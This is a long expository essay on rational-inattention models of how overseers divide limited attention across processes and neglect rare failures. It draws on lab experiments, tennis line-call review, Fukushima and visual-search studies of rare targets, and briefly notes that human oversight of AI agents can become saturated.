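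For the warning light that is right 90 percent of the time in either state, both values of D are 1.76 nats, and two independent lights would give 3.52. The failure probability doesn't enter the calculation, so the information cost is the same for a reliable machine as for an unreliable one. Under mutual information, the cost is about 200 times lower for a process that fails once in 1,000 times than for one that fails half the time. That difference makes sense for someone who glances at the light and usually learns nothing new. But a technician who has to take a measurement does the same work even when expecting a normal result.

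Pomatto and colleagues give a second example, a coin that lands on one side 80 percent of the time, with heads and tails equally likely to be that side. Under mutual information, seeing one flip costs 0.19λ, and seeing endless flips, which reveals the bias for certain, costs 0.69λ, only 3.6 times as much. Under their own formula, each flip costs as much as the last, so certainty has an infinite cost. If each entry in a machine's log is weak evidence about its condition, their formula surely better describes the work of an overseer who reads a thousand entries.

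Mutual information also treats all distinctions as equally hard to make. Suppose national income per person is some whole number of dollars between 20,000 and 80,000, all equally likely. By this measure, finding out whether it exceeds 50,000 is as hard as finding out whether it is odd or even. That is reasonable for someone reading the published figure, since the first and last digits are printed side by side. But for the statisticians who measure income, the second task is practically impossible, and with the coefficients that Pomatto and colleagues suggest, it is several thousand times as hard as the first. Similarly, an overseer can read "bearing worn" on a screen as easily as "bearing broken", but diagnosing the wear from vibration data is much harder than noticing the break.

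The coefficients can also differ by direction. One corrupted record can show that a backup system is failing, but a clean sample never quite shows that it is sound. Pomatto and colleagues' model can assign different costs to looking for evidence of failure and looking for evidence of soundness, by giving β₁ and β₂ different values. With even prior odds, mutual information must assign the same cost to both.

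For the threshold, what matters most is that this cost doesn't depend on p. Relative to letting the process run, any way of looking gains

p × (L − c) × (share of failures caught) − (1 − p) × c × (share of working processes stopped)

When failures are rare, 1 − p is close to 1, so p and L affect the gain only through the product p × (L − c). If the cost of looking doesn't depend on p, the overseer starts looking once that product reaches a fixed level. The threshold is therefore inversely proportional to L − c, as it is with a fixed cost per look. If the coefficients made the threshold 1 in 2,875 at a loss of $100, it would be about 1 in 5,800 at $200. An overseer under the log-likelihood ratio cost can still choose a partial look, so a choice of signals alone is not enough to produce the exponential fall.

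This approach is weak in that someone has to supply the coefficients. Pomatto and colleagues offer a rule for quantities on a scale, where nearby values are harder to tell apart, but "failing" and "working" usually aren't points on such a scale. The assumption of constant marginal cost can also be wrong, because opening a log may take longer than reading ten more lines of it.

### Letters in unlikely places

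An experiment by Shaw and Shaw (1977), reported in *Optimal allocation of cognitive resources to spatial locations*, casts some doubt on whether mutual information is the right measure even for reading a display. It tested how people spread their attention over a small area. On each trial, an E, a T or a V appeared briefly at one of eight positions around a circle, and the participant had to say which letter it was. The four participants knew in advance how likely each position was. Woodford (2012) reanalyses the data in *Inattentive Valuation and Reference-Dependent Choice*.

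When the letter was equally likely to appear at any of the eight positions, three of the four participants were about equally accurate at all of them. The experimenters then made the letter most likely to appear at the top or bottom of the circle and least likely at the far left or right. The same three became more accurate at the top and bottom and less accurate at the sides. The fourth was erratic in both conditions. The likely positions were opposite each other, so participants had no reason to move their gaze from the center, and Woodford concludes that the change was in how they processed what they saw.

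Mutual information predicts no such change. Only the letter affects the reward, so someone free to choose any signal would learn the letter and ignore its position, making errors equally often everywhere. Woodford then considers a person who cannot help noticing the position. Let πᵢ be the probability of position i, eᵢ the error rate there, h(eᵢ) the uncertainty that remains about the letter, and θ the price of information. Apart from terms that the person can't affect, they minimise the sum over all positions of

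πᵢ × [eᵢ − θ h(eᵢ)]

The probability πᵢ multiplies the whole expression, so a lower probability reduces a position's importance and the attention it requires by the same proportion, and the best error rate is the same at every position. The prediction is still wrong if capacity is fixed. When some positions are more likely than others, there is less to learn about where the letter is, which leaves more capacity for identifying it, so accuracy should have improved everywhere.

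Woodford proposes that the cost of attention depends on the capacity to notice something, whether or not people use it. He measures the cost of a way of looking by the most information it could convey under any set of probabilities, rather than the average it conveys under the actual ones. Being ready to read a letter at the far left takes as much capacity even when letters rarely appear there, so being equally ready everywhere is no longer worthwhile. La’O (2012), in *Discussion of “Inattentive Valuation and Reference-Dependent Choice”*, considers a simpler case with two positions, where the letter appears at one of them 90 percent of the time. Error rates at the two positions are equal under mutual information, but higher at the unlikely position under Woodford's cost. La’O notes that Woodford's predictions fit the data quite well, but that other costs could produce the same pattern, provided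 the ratio of cost to benefit varies with the probability.

Four participants, one of them erratic, are a small basis for choosing a theory of attention. Gobell, Tseng and Sperling (2004), in *The spatial distribution of visual attention*, observe that probability matching explains the results equally well. People who match probabilities divide their efforts in proportion to how often each outcome occurs, even when another division would work better. If the participants did this, their behavior is not evidence that they were optimising under Woodford's cost. But they still made more errors where letters were rare, which the standard cost does not explain.

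Maćkowiak and colleagues respond that the experiment didn't give people information in the form the theory assumes. They say participants had to search the whole screen, when the ideal signal might have been a single letter in the middle. Their suggestion that people searched with their eyes fits poorly with a design that encouraged participants to look at the center. Their objection to the form of the information is stronger, because the experiment didn't offer a signal that reported the letter without its position.

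### Dashboards, logs and machines

Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2017), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, identify invariance under compression as the property that separates mutual information from a broad class of similar costs. Under this property, merging situations that have the same payoffs does not change what people choose. Shaw and Shaw's participants, for example, would treat a T at the top and a T at the side as simply a T. Caplin and colleagues regard this as an ideal form of attention and list several ways people depart from it, including the one Woodford found involving likelihoods.

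A well-designed dashboard can combine the readings from many processes before the overseer looks. If one lamp comes on whenever any of 50 pumps needs to be shut down, the overseer doesn't have to find out which pump it is or what went wrong before deciding to act. The information is already there, and on most days reading it means confirming that nothing has changed. It is reasonable to model that task as taking a constant amount of effort per unit of mutual information. The model suits 50 separate gauges less well, because the overseer has to search them and may be less ready for a change in a gauge that hardly ever moves.

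Investigating a log is closer to Pomatto and colleagues' account. Each entry adds a little evidence, and the overseer must read roughly as many entries to rule out a fault in a reliable system as in an unreliable one. Opening up a machine is closer to having a fixed cost per look, since most of the expense comes from stopping production and removing the cover. Maćkowiak and colleagues themselves expect different models of cost to suit different situations.

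The choice makes a practical difference when a failure is both rare and expensive. For example, a failure might cost $200 and have a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening. At the prices used above, an overseer would give it some attention if a clear lamp reported it, but none if finding it meant reading the log.

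## How is attention divided among many processes, and what share do rare disasters get?

The thresholds for a single process are for a given price of attention, λ. When an overseer has many processes and a fixed attention capacity, κ, that price depends on which other processes need watching.

### Sharing a fixed capacity

Suppose each process has a setting that the overseer must keep matched to changing conditions, such as the flow of coolant through a tank. The loss grows with the square of the error, so an error twice as large costs four times as much. Let Wᵢ be the expected hourly loss from process i if the overseer never checks its conditions. This weight reflects both how much an error matters and how uncertain the overseer is to begin with. If the conditions follow a normal distribution, each bit of attention halves the typical error and so cuts the loss to a quarter:

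remaining loss on process i = Wᵢ × 2^(−2κᵢ)

Here κᵢ is the number of bits the overseer spends on process i, and the κᵢ cannot add up to more than κ.

A small extra amount of attention saves an amount proportional to the loss that remains on the process receiving it, so the overseer should give each extra amount to the process with the largest remaining loss. Suppose an overseer has 2 bits to divide among three processes, A, B and C, with weights of $16, $4 and $1. The first bit goes to A and reduces its loss from $16 to $4, the same as B's. The overseer then splits the second bit equally between A and B, which reduces the loss on each to $2. C gets no attention because its loss of $1 is still smaller than theirs when the capacity runs out.

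In general, every watched process ends with the same remaining loss, θ, and receives

κᵢ = ½ log₂(Wᵢ / θ)

A process whose weight is already at or below θ receives nothing. Maćkowiak and colleagues refer to this kind of solution as reversed water-filling.

Now add a fourth process, D, with a weight of $16, and leave the overseer's capacity at 2 bits.

| Process | Loss if never checked | Bits, before D | Remaining loss, before D | Bits, with D | Remaining loss, with D |
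|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $16 | 1.5 | $2 | 1 | $4 |
| B | $4 | 0.5 | $2 | 0 | $4 |
| C | $1 | 0 | $1 | 0 | $1 |
| D | $16 | | | 1 | $4 |
| Total | | 2 | $5 | 2 | $13 |

Nobody is watching B anymore, although it is no safer and no less important than before. An investigator who later asked why would find no explanation in B's own records.

### The price of attention inside a busy control room

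Economists call the saving per unit from a small increase in capacity the shadow price of capacity. In this example it is 2θ per nat, or about 1.39θ per bit, so it rises from $2.77 to $5.55 per bit when D arrives. This shadow price is the λ of the one-process problem. An overseer who looked at B alone, with λ set at $5.55 per bit, would also leave it unwatched.

Adding processes that need attention therefore raises the inattention threshold p* for all the others. Consider 1,000 of the processes from the earlier example, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, a failure loss of $100 and an intervention cost of $1. If the overseer has a total capacity of 3.2 bits for all of them, λ is $20 per nat and the overseer misses 34 percent of failures. Doubling the number of processes without adding capacity raises λ to about $23.60 and the share of failures missed to 63 percent. Because there are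 also twice as many failures, the average number missed per period rises from 0.34 to 1.26. The threshold rises from 1 in 2,875 to about 1 in 1,600, so the overseer stops checking a process that fails once in 2,000 times, which they previously checked occasionally.

The change is hard to see from outside, because most processes work whether or not anyone is watching. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar condition, oversight saturation, in people who supervise AI agents. The agents' activity compounds with their number until human scrutiny is no longer meaningful, and this can go on long before any particular failure gets through. The paper attributes the decline partly to fatigue and excessive trust, which the shadow price leaves out, so oversight may deteriorate faster than the arithmetic implies.

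An employer can also use the shadow price to value more staff. With all four processes running, a second overseer with 2 bits of their own could reduce the total loss from $13 an hour to about $5.80, so they would be worth hiring at any wage below about $7.20 an hour.

These results assume that the processes are unrelated and that the overseer has to check each one separately. If a single valve has to match the combined flow from two pumps, the overseer needs to know only the total. Maćkowiak and colleagues show that the best signal in such a case is about the total, and that a person who controls several related things will often track a combination of them. When the overseer does have to check each process separately, the same rule can produce very uneven attention. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe a model in which price-setting firms must study their own costs and the wider economy separately.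 Firms' own conditions are far more volatile, so the firms devote almost all their attention to them and respond slowly to changes in the wider economy.

### Preparing for something that will probably not happen

In *Inattention to Rare Events* (2011), Bartosz Maćkowiak and Mirko Wiederholt apply this reasoning to disasters. They ask why so few people had thought about what to do in the financial crisis of 2008, the European debt crisis or the Fukushima nuclear accident. In their model, tomorrow will bring either normal times or a rare event. People must decide today what they would do in each case, because they will have to act quickly once the event arrives. They don't know the best action in either case, but by thinking they can reduce their uncertainty about the two actions by up to κ bits in total.

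Each case works like a process in the earlier example, with a weight made up of three parts: its probability p, the cost of a mistake δ, and the initial uncertainty about the best action Σ. With r for the rare event and n for normal times, the attention that the rare event receives is

κᵣ = κ/2 + ¼ log₂ R, where R = (pᵣ δᵣ Σᵣ) / (pₙ δₙ Σₙ)

If this comes out negative, κᵣ is zero and people don't think about the rare event at all.

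Suppose a rare event is 1,000 times less likely than normal times, but mistakes are equally harmful in both and the initial uncertainty is the same. Someone with 6 bits of attention allocates 5.49 to normal times and 0.51 to the rare event. Someone with fewer than about 5 bits gives them all to normal times.

When people pay some attention to both ordinary and rare events, the expected loss from mistakes in each, multiplied by the event's probability, is the same. Mistakes in an event that is 1,000 times rarer therefore cause an expected loss 1,000 times larger when it happens. Competent performance on ordinary days is no evidence that the same people will cope with an emergency.

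Raising the stakes does not alter this ratio. If mistakes in the rare event become 16 times as costly, the person with 6 bits moves one whole bit to it. This cuts the average squared error there to a quarter, so the loss in the rare event rises only fourfold. Normal times have lost a bit, and the loss there rises fourfold too. (The ratio is smaller when the rare event gets no attention. With 4 bits and equal stakes it is 256, because people have too little capacity to prepare very well even for normal times.)

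### Planning is different from detecting

Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's model is about what to do in an emergency, and it assumes that everyone will recognise the emergency when it comes. The overseer in the one-process problem has the opposite difficulty, knowing that a failing process needs stopping but not whether this one is failing. Sundaresan (2022), in *Emergency Preparation and Uncertainty Persistence*, illustrates the difference with an election, where people can study who is likely to win or what would follow from each result. People do both, but most models of rational inattention cover only the first.

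The distinction affects how far a large loss can make up for a low probability. In the earlier detection example, with mutual information at a constant price, doubling the failure loss lowered the threshold 150-fold. A plan, however, takes as much thought for an unlikely emergency as for a likely one. In Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's model, people ignore the rare event if

pᵣ < λ / (2 δᵣ Σᵣ)

with λ per nat, so doubling the cost of a mistake only halves the threshold. A control room could therefore have an alarm for a very rare accident and no instructions for dealing with it.

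Thinking harder once the emergency begins only partly solves the problem. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt consider people who can absorb some further information at that point, the same amount in the rare event as in normal times. This reduces the loss in both cases by the same proportion, so the ratio between the losses stays the same as long as both cases received some attention beforehand. Sundaresan also lets people catch up afterwards and finds that they do so only partly.

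Skill from normal operation carries over to emergencies less than the correlation between the best actions in the two cases might suggest. If the correlation is 0.5, even perfect knowledge of normal operation removes only a quarter of the uncertainty about the best action in an emergency. At 0.9, it removes 81 percent. Flying by hand every day may remove close to 81 percent of a pilot's uncertainty about what to do when the autopilot fails, while only ever watching the autopilot may remove well under a quarter.

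### What makes people prepare even less

Limited liability is one reason companies prepare less for rare disasters than the probabilities alone would justify. A company can't lose more than it owns, and its managers can't lose much more than their jobs. Suppose an accident with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year would do $10 billion of damage without a plan and $5 billion with one. If the company can lose at most $1 billion, the plan prevents an average of $5 million of damage a year but saves the company nothing, because it would lose $1 billion either way.

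Maćkowiak and Wiederholt show that a milder limit also reduces the reward for thinking about the rare event by more than it reduces the reward for thinking about normal times, even if it gives the same protection in both. People are already less prepared for the rare event, so they make larger mistakes there and reach the limit more often. The proof requires that the protection is not too generous and that a mistake of a given size causes the same loss in both cases, though they extend the result to some cases where the loss is larger in the rare event.

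People also prepare less for an emergency when they want to act as others do. If nobody else has studied the emergency, their actions will not reflect the facts, so anyone who wants to match those actions gains less from learning the facts. Suppose each person's best action is halfway between the average action of others and the action that best fits the facts. With 6 bits of attention to divide and an event 1,000 times rarer than normal times, this reduces attention to the event from 0.51 bits to 0.02.

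Companies may want to make the same choices as others because failing together is safer than failing alone. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's October 2011 discussion paper notes that of 15 leading American and European banks, 12 still had the same chief executive in 2010 as before September 2008, and two more had promoted a senior insider. This fits the idea that boards punish failure lightly when everyone has failed, although it doesn't show that bankers expected leniency before the crisis. By their 2014 revision, they thought imitation had mattered less than limited liability in the cases they discuss.

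Quiet periods have a similar effect, even on people who learn correctly from experience. In one of Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's examples, the true probability of the rare event is 1 in 100 per period. People start with the right estimate, held about as firmly as if they had watched 100 periods and seen the event once. After 100 quiet periods, which happen by luck more than a third of the time, their estimate falls to 1 in 200. By the attention formula, this lowers attention to the rare event by another quarter of a bit. When the event happens, the estimate returns at once to about 1 in 100, so attention is lowest just before the event and jumps just after it.

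The example assumes that people always notice the event when it occurs. Unnoticed failures would lower the estimate further, much as unrecorded variances do in accounting.

In Sundaresan's model, people who were unprepared for one event are likely to be badly prepared for the next. They are unsure what will come, so they must consider many possibilities, each fairly unlikely. They prepare more in total but less for each possibility. In Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's example, by contrast, people know after a disaster exactly which disaster to study. An overseer after an unexplained failure is probably closer to Sundaresan's case.

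### The missing page at Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant in Japan, and then a tsunami knocked out all but one of its emergency diesel generators. Without cooling, the fuel rods overheated, and steam and hydrogen built up inside the reactor buildings. The workers and their managers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco) decided to vent the Unit 1 reactor to reduce the pressure. According to Maćkowiak and Wiederholt, the workers found no instructions in the emergency manual for venting a reactor without electricity. They improvised through the night. At about 2:30 the next afternoon they confirmed that the pressure was falling, but soon afterwards a hydrogen explosion destroyed the reactor building.

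The workers knew that the cooling had failed but had no plan, so the case suits this model better than a model of detection. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt attribute the missing plan to the low probability of the event, Tepco's limited liability, and the weak connection between running a plant on an ordinary day and saving it in a blackout. They quote an aide to Japan's prime minister who described Tepco as "a company for stable times".

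They also argue that the event was unlikely but not unthinkable. In 869, the Jogan earthquake sent a tsunami more than two miles inland in the same region. Someone raised this at a June 2009 meeting of a commission on the plant's safety, which several Tepco officials attended.

Markets even priced the risk of default at Lehman Brothers, the investment bank whose collapse marked the worst point of the financial crisis. The cost of insuring its debt implied an average one-year chance of default of about 0.2 percent before August 2007 and 3 percent between then and September 2008. On the weekend before the bankruptcy, officials and bankers still spent nearly all of their meeting planning a sale of the bank and little of it on what to do if a sale was impossible.

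These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt chose events that had gone badly. The page could also be missing from Tepco's manual because managers sensibly gave their time to likelier problems, because they expected others to bear most of the damage, or because they thought such a tsunami far less likely than it was. *Lack of preparation for rare events* (Maćkowiak and Wiederholt, 2018), the published version of the paper, describes the people in its model as "consciously unprepared", but it is hard to establish from a missing page that Tepco's managers were.

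### When is neglect a mistake?

Some neglect is efficient. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt compare people's choices with those of a planner who cares about everyone's welfare but cannot increase anyone's capacity. The two are identical when people bear their losses in full and have no reason to copy each other. The planner would also accept a loss 1,000 times larger in the rare event and leave some pages of the manual blank. In the four-process example, forcing the overseer to give C half a bit of attention would cut the loss there by 50 cents, but taking that attention from A and D would raise the total loss from $13 to $15.80.

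This conclusion comes from adding up losses from separate periods, and it may not hold where gains and losses compound. *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, by Eden, Samuelson and Steiner, studies a person whose choice affects long-run growth and finds that the best choice generally depends on how it performs in extremely unlikely circumstances. This is a reason to be careful with the word "efficient" when a failure could end the enterprise, although the model is not about attention.

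In other cases the neglect suits the overseer but not the people who would bear the loss. The planner counts all the damage, including the part that limited liability lets a company or manager escape, and so wants more thought given to the rare event even if normal operation suffers somewhat. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt suggest that a bank's owners should require its managers to plan for severe stress, and that regulators should require a "living will", a plan for closing the bank in an orderly way, because the owners have limited liability too. The Dodd-Frank Act requires such plans in the United States. In a column written early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Maćkowiak and Wiederholt extended the argument to laws that subsidise or require preparation for rare events.

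People's tendency to copy each other is a weaker argument for such laws. A person who studies the emergency improves the average response, which can benefit everyone, but also makes that response harder for others to predict. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt find that either effect can be larger, so people who copy each other may think too little about the emergency, too much, or the right amount.

A third explanation is that the overseer misjudges the probability of failure, which distorts planning as well as checking. If someone with 6 bits believes the 1-in-1,000 event is 1 in 10,000, they give it no attention instead of 0.51 bits, which about doubles the loss if it happens. Making them liable for more of the damage would help only indirectly, because they would still multiply the larger loss by too low a probability.

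*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that people tend to buy less insurance against unlikely catastrophes than classical economic theory predicts. One explanation it discusses is the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, so they overestimate vivid dangers and underestimate dull ones. An overseer who relied on this heuristic might watch closely for fires and overlook the slow corruption of a backup.

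Overseers who know their estimates are poor can take that into account. *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (Melo, 2026) models a person who chooses what to learn while guarding against the least favorable probabilities that are reasonably close to their own. In one example, a consumer chooses among five insurance plans, only one of which is right for them. They estimate the plans' chances of being the right one at 42, 23, 16, 11 and 8 percent. If they fully trust these estimates, they choose only between the two most likely plans and pick the most likely one 94 percent of the time. As their distrust grows, they add the other plans to those they consider, one at a time, until they consider all five and pick the most likely one only 43 percent of the time. By the same logic, an overseer who doubts the official failure rates should give some attention to processes they could ignore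 if those rates were right, though the theory doesn't determine how much doubt is reasonable.

Melo's consumer still knows that there are five plans. A failure that nobody has imagined isn't on the overseer's list, so it has no probability to adjust. Its p in the attention formula is zero, so it gets no attention, however large the loss or the overseer's capacity. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that this situation is normal for AI agents. Developers build them to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions, so no one can list all of their possible actions and failures before they are in use. The paper concludes that people have to assess what agents are doing while they run.

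Some preparation is useful against failures nobody has listed, because the same action is right for many of them. Tepco did not need to foresee that particular tsunami to write a page on venting a reactor without electricity, since the instructions would have applied in a blackout from any cause.

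## Do people allocate attention this way, and what do they miss?

The theory predicts that people will make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and that they will examine an outcome less as it becomes less likely. Economists have tested both predictions in the laboratory over the past decade or so. Psychologists had already collected much of the evidence on rare events, mostly without this theory in mind.

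### Counting red balls

In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) showed students at Columbia and New York University a screen of 100 balls and asked them, for example, whether 49 or 51 were red. There was no time limit, so students could be almost certain of the answer if they counted carefully, but very few did.

In the experiment on stakes, each of 52 students answered 50 questions at each of four reward levels. A correct answer gave them a 5, 40, 70 or 95 percent chance of winning $40. The last column of the table shows how accurate they should have been if the price of attention, λ, had stayed at the level implied by the first row.

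| Chance of $40 for a correct answer | Correct answers | Prediction if λ is constant |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67% | 67% |
| 40% | 71% | 99.7% |
| 70% | 72% | 99.995% |
| 95% | 75% | 99.9999% |

Accuracy rose with the reward, as the general form of the theory requires. That form assumes only that people weigh the value of information against some cost, and 81 percent of the students showed no significant departure from it. But the version with a constant cost, λ, per unit of mutual information fit badly, because λ would have to be about 12 times as high to explain the last row as to explain the first.

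Dean and Neligh also compared pairs of reward levels separately for each student, because pooling careful and careless students could exaggerate the model's failure. In 66 of 221 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the constant-price model predicts, and in 8 it rose faster.

In the theory's most reassuring result, doubling the loss from a failure from $100 to $200, with a constant λ, made it worthwhile to check for failures 150 times rarer. That result depends on people responding very strongly to stakes, and these students barely responded. However, the stakes were small. Only one question counted for payment, so a correct answer was worth about 1 cent on average at the lowest reward and 19 cents at the highest.

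Another experiment, with 23 students, tested whether some distinctions are harder than others. In one version, between 41 and 60 balls were red, and students had to say whether the number was in the lower or upper half of that range. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points for each ball further from 50. If the effort of paying attention were proportional to mutual information, the error rate would be the same for 51 red balls as for 60, because both call for the same answer. If overseers behave like these students, they should be more likely to miss a pressure slightly over the limit than one far over it.

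Dean and Neligh found that the best-fitting models of attention costs let people respond more flexibly to incentives and make similar situations harder to tell apart. The published version, *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2023), reaches the same conclusion.

The theory did better on one of its stranger predictions, that adding a new option can make an old one more popular by giving people a reason to look more carefully. Dean and Neligh offered students a choice between a sure payoff and an alternative that paid slightly more in one state and less in the other. When the alternative was the better choice, students took it 28 percent of the time. That share rose to 56 percent when a third option was added that paid a lot in one state and nothing in the other, presumably because students looked more carefully.

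### When one answer becomes unlikely

Dean and Neligh tested the effect of prior beliefs by telling 54 students how likely each answer was before they saw the balls. A correct answer paid $10. The rarer answer is analogous to a failure in an automated process.

| Probability of the rarer answer | Missed when it was true | Given when it was false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 23% |
| 40% | 38% | 12% |
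| 25% | 40% | 10% |
| 15% | 51% | 9% |

As an answer became rarer, students missed it more often and gave it wrongly less often, as the model predicts and like the overseer in the one-process example. But they kept looking more than the constant-price model predicts. In that model, a student stops looking once the prior odds alone make them as confident as looking did when the answers were equally likely. Only about 30 percent of the students who had reached that point always gave the common answer.

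The students' extra looking achieved little. When the rarer answer had a 15 percent chance, they answered correctly about 85 percent of the time overall, which they could have matched by always choosing the more common answer without looking. Senders's observers, who checked slow dials too often, and Sheridan and Rouse's participants, who avoided long gaps between samples, made a similar mistake. In simple tasks with modest stakes, then, people seem to err towards looking when they could safely stop.

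### Is capacity fixed?

If people have a fixed capacity, as in Sims's original model, their accuracy in a task like Dean and Neligh's should not change with the reward. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025) turned this into a general test in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*. If capacity is fixed, a person should never do better on one problem by using the way of gathering information they chose for another.

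Dean and Neligh's students did not behave as if they had a fixed capacity for attention. When a correct answer was worth 5 points, they earned an average of 3.34, but they would have earned 3.55 if they had looked as carefully as they did when it was worth 40. People with a fixed capacity would have had no reason to give up those points, though people who find looking tiresome would.

Caplin and colleagues also rejected fixed capacity in experiments where people counted balls or identified the most common shape on a screen. They could not reject it when people judged the size of an angle, perhaps because looking longer doesn't help much, or when people counted correct equations. The equation task had only two reward levels to compare, and people were already right more than 80 percent of the time at low rewards, which left little room to improve.

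These results suggest that people who can take as long as they like weigh the effort of paying more attention against its benefit, rather than dividing up a fixed amount of attention. The results are weaker evidence about an overseer on a shift, who can't spend an extra minute on one process without leaving the others unwatched.

### Attention to other people

People often have to judge how likely a problem is from someone else's behavior. In *Rational Inattention in Games* (2024), Almog and Martin had buyers decide whether to accept a seller's price for a product whose value took mental effort to work out. When sellers were given a better alternative to making a sale, they asked the high price more often. Buyers responded by making fewer mistakes about value, which suggests that they paid more attention when they had more reason to be suspicious. The standard mutual-information model could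 not fully explain the change.

Spurlino (2026), in *Rationally inattentive and strategically (Un)sophisticated*, found a limit to this ability. Two players each decided whether to accept a deal that would benefit one of them at the other's expense. It went ahead only if both accepted. A player whose opponent can easily see who benefits should be wary, because the opponent will tend to accept only the deals that hurt the player. The vast majority of participants ignored how hard it was for their opponent to see who would benefit. They did adjust when they played against a computer whose strategy they knew, so they seem to have had trouble predicting what another person would notice. An overseer who relies on a colleague's check faces the same difficulty.

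### Tennis umpires under review

Professional tennis provides evidence from people doing their normal job. In 2006, top tournaments began to let players challenge line calls. Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs the ball's path with an average error of 3.6 millimeters, determined whether the challenged call was right. Some tournaments had recorded Hawk-Eye data for television before they allowed challenges, so *Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) could compare the original calls in 109 matches without review and 589 matches with it.

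| Mistakes per 100 balls landing within 100 mm of the line | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in, called out | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| Ball out, called in | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| All mistakes before correction | 13.9 | 12.5 |

The clearest change was in the kind of mistake officials made. They wrongly called "in" a larger share of the balls that landed less than 20 millimeters outside the line, up 8.5 percentage points from about 25 percent.

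Almog and colleagues attribute this to what happens after a correction. A wrong "out" call stops the point, which can't be resumed. The umpire then has to decide whether to replay the point or award it to the challenger, and one of the players is likely to be angry. Within a match, officials whose "out" call had just been overturned became more likely to call later close balls in. After an overturned "in" call, they became more likely to call close balls out, but this shift was about 9 percentage points smaller for each reversal.

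The February 2025 version of the paper fits a rational inattention model to these calls in two steps. The first step uses only the matches without review, in which officials were right on 85 percent of their "in" calls and 88 percent of their "out" calls. If a correct call is worth 1 point and a wrong one 0, this accuracy implies that attention has a disutility of about half a point per nat. The model lets this disutility differ slightly between balls that are in and balls that are out.

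The second step assumes that these prices did not change when review began, and estimates how much worse mistakes must have felt to explain the new pattern of calls. By this estimate, umpires cared 37 percent more about wrongly calling a ball out. Since review corrected about 22 percent of those mistakes, each correction would have to be worth about −1.7 on a scale where an uncorrected mistake is worth 0. Taken literally, this means umpires would much rather have let such a mistake stand than have it corrected in front of the crowd.

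That number depends heavily on the model, which treats calls as equally hard to judge at any distance from the line. But without review, officials were wrong about a third of the time when the ball landed within 20 millimeters of the line, and only about 9 percent of the time when it landed between 20 and 100 millimeters away. Dean and Neligh's experiment with students showed the same weakness in the theory. The model also attributes the whole change to the discomfort of being overruled, although officials may have learned from Hawk-Eye where they tended to go wrong.

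It is uncertain whether the officials paid more attention. They made fewer mistakes in total, but in a later version of the paper that adjusts for differences between tournaments, the fall could be due to chance. When the comparison in that version is limited to tournaments that appear in the data both with and without review, the shift from one kind of mistake to the other is smaller and could also be due to chance. Almog and colleagues conclude that, for the closest balls, officials saw no better than before but responded differently to what they saw.

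The change in officials' calls still affects whether review is worth adopting. Review left 9.0 mistakes per 100 close balls, compared with the 10.2 it would have left if officials had kept calling as they did before. But if wrongly calling a ball in did more than about four times as much harm as wrongly calling it out, the change would have made review less valuable.

### Rare targets

In Dean and Neligh's experiments, even the least likely answer was correct 15 percent of the time, but an overseer may look at hundreds of healthy processes before meeting one that is failing. Psychologists call the share of examined cases that contain a target its prevalence, and have found that people miss a larger share of targets when prevalence is low.

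Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, even though the tools were no harder to see.

Wolfe and a larger group of colleagues repeated the comparison with simulated X-rays of baggage in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007). Misses again rose sharply when targets were rare. They then tested 125 recruits to the American airport security service who had just finished training, in *Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners* (2013). The recruits also found a larger share of the threats when half the bags contained one than when at most one in 20 did.

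The strongest evidence comes from a hospital study, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of a breast screening service, over nine months so that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half of the cases were cancers, and missed 12 percent. Prevalence may not explain the whole gap, because the readers in the second session also knew they were in a study and had no clinic to run.

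Mitroff and Biggs studied much rarer targets in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (2014), using millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for banned items in X-rayed bags. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared in more than 1 percent of bags, but only 27 percent of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15 percent.

Unlike the other studies, the game had dozens of kinds of banned item, so a player could expect to find something fairly often and had good reason to keep searching, even when a particular kind was rare. The result therefore resembles Shaw and Shaw's finding that people are worse at reading letters in unlikely places. Mutual information at a constant price again predicts no such difference, because every banned item calls for the same response. Players may have missed some items because they had never seen them before and didn't know they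 were banned. Overseers are often in the same position as the players, since they may deal with some fault every day but meet each particular fault only once in a career.

### Are these misses chosen?

A rationally inattentive person would also miss more targets as they became rarer, so the misses alone don't show whether people are doing what the theory describes or failing in some other way. Psychologists have concentrated on three explanations: people may demand stronger evidence before reporting a target, give up the search sooner, or look straight at a rare target without recognising it.

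Signal detection theory offers the first explanation. It separates how well a person can tell a target from a non-target (their sensitivity) from how much evidence they require before reporting a target (their criterion). In the 2007 baggage experiments, people missed more targets when targets were rare, but they also raised fewer false alarms. Their sensitivity hardly changed, so Wolfe and colleagues attributed the effect to a stricter criterion.

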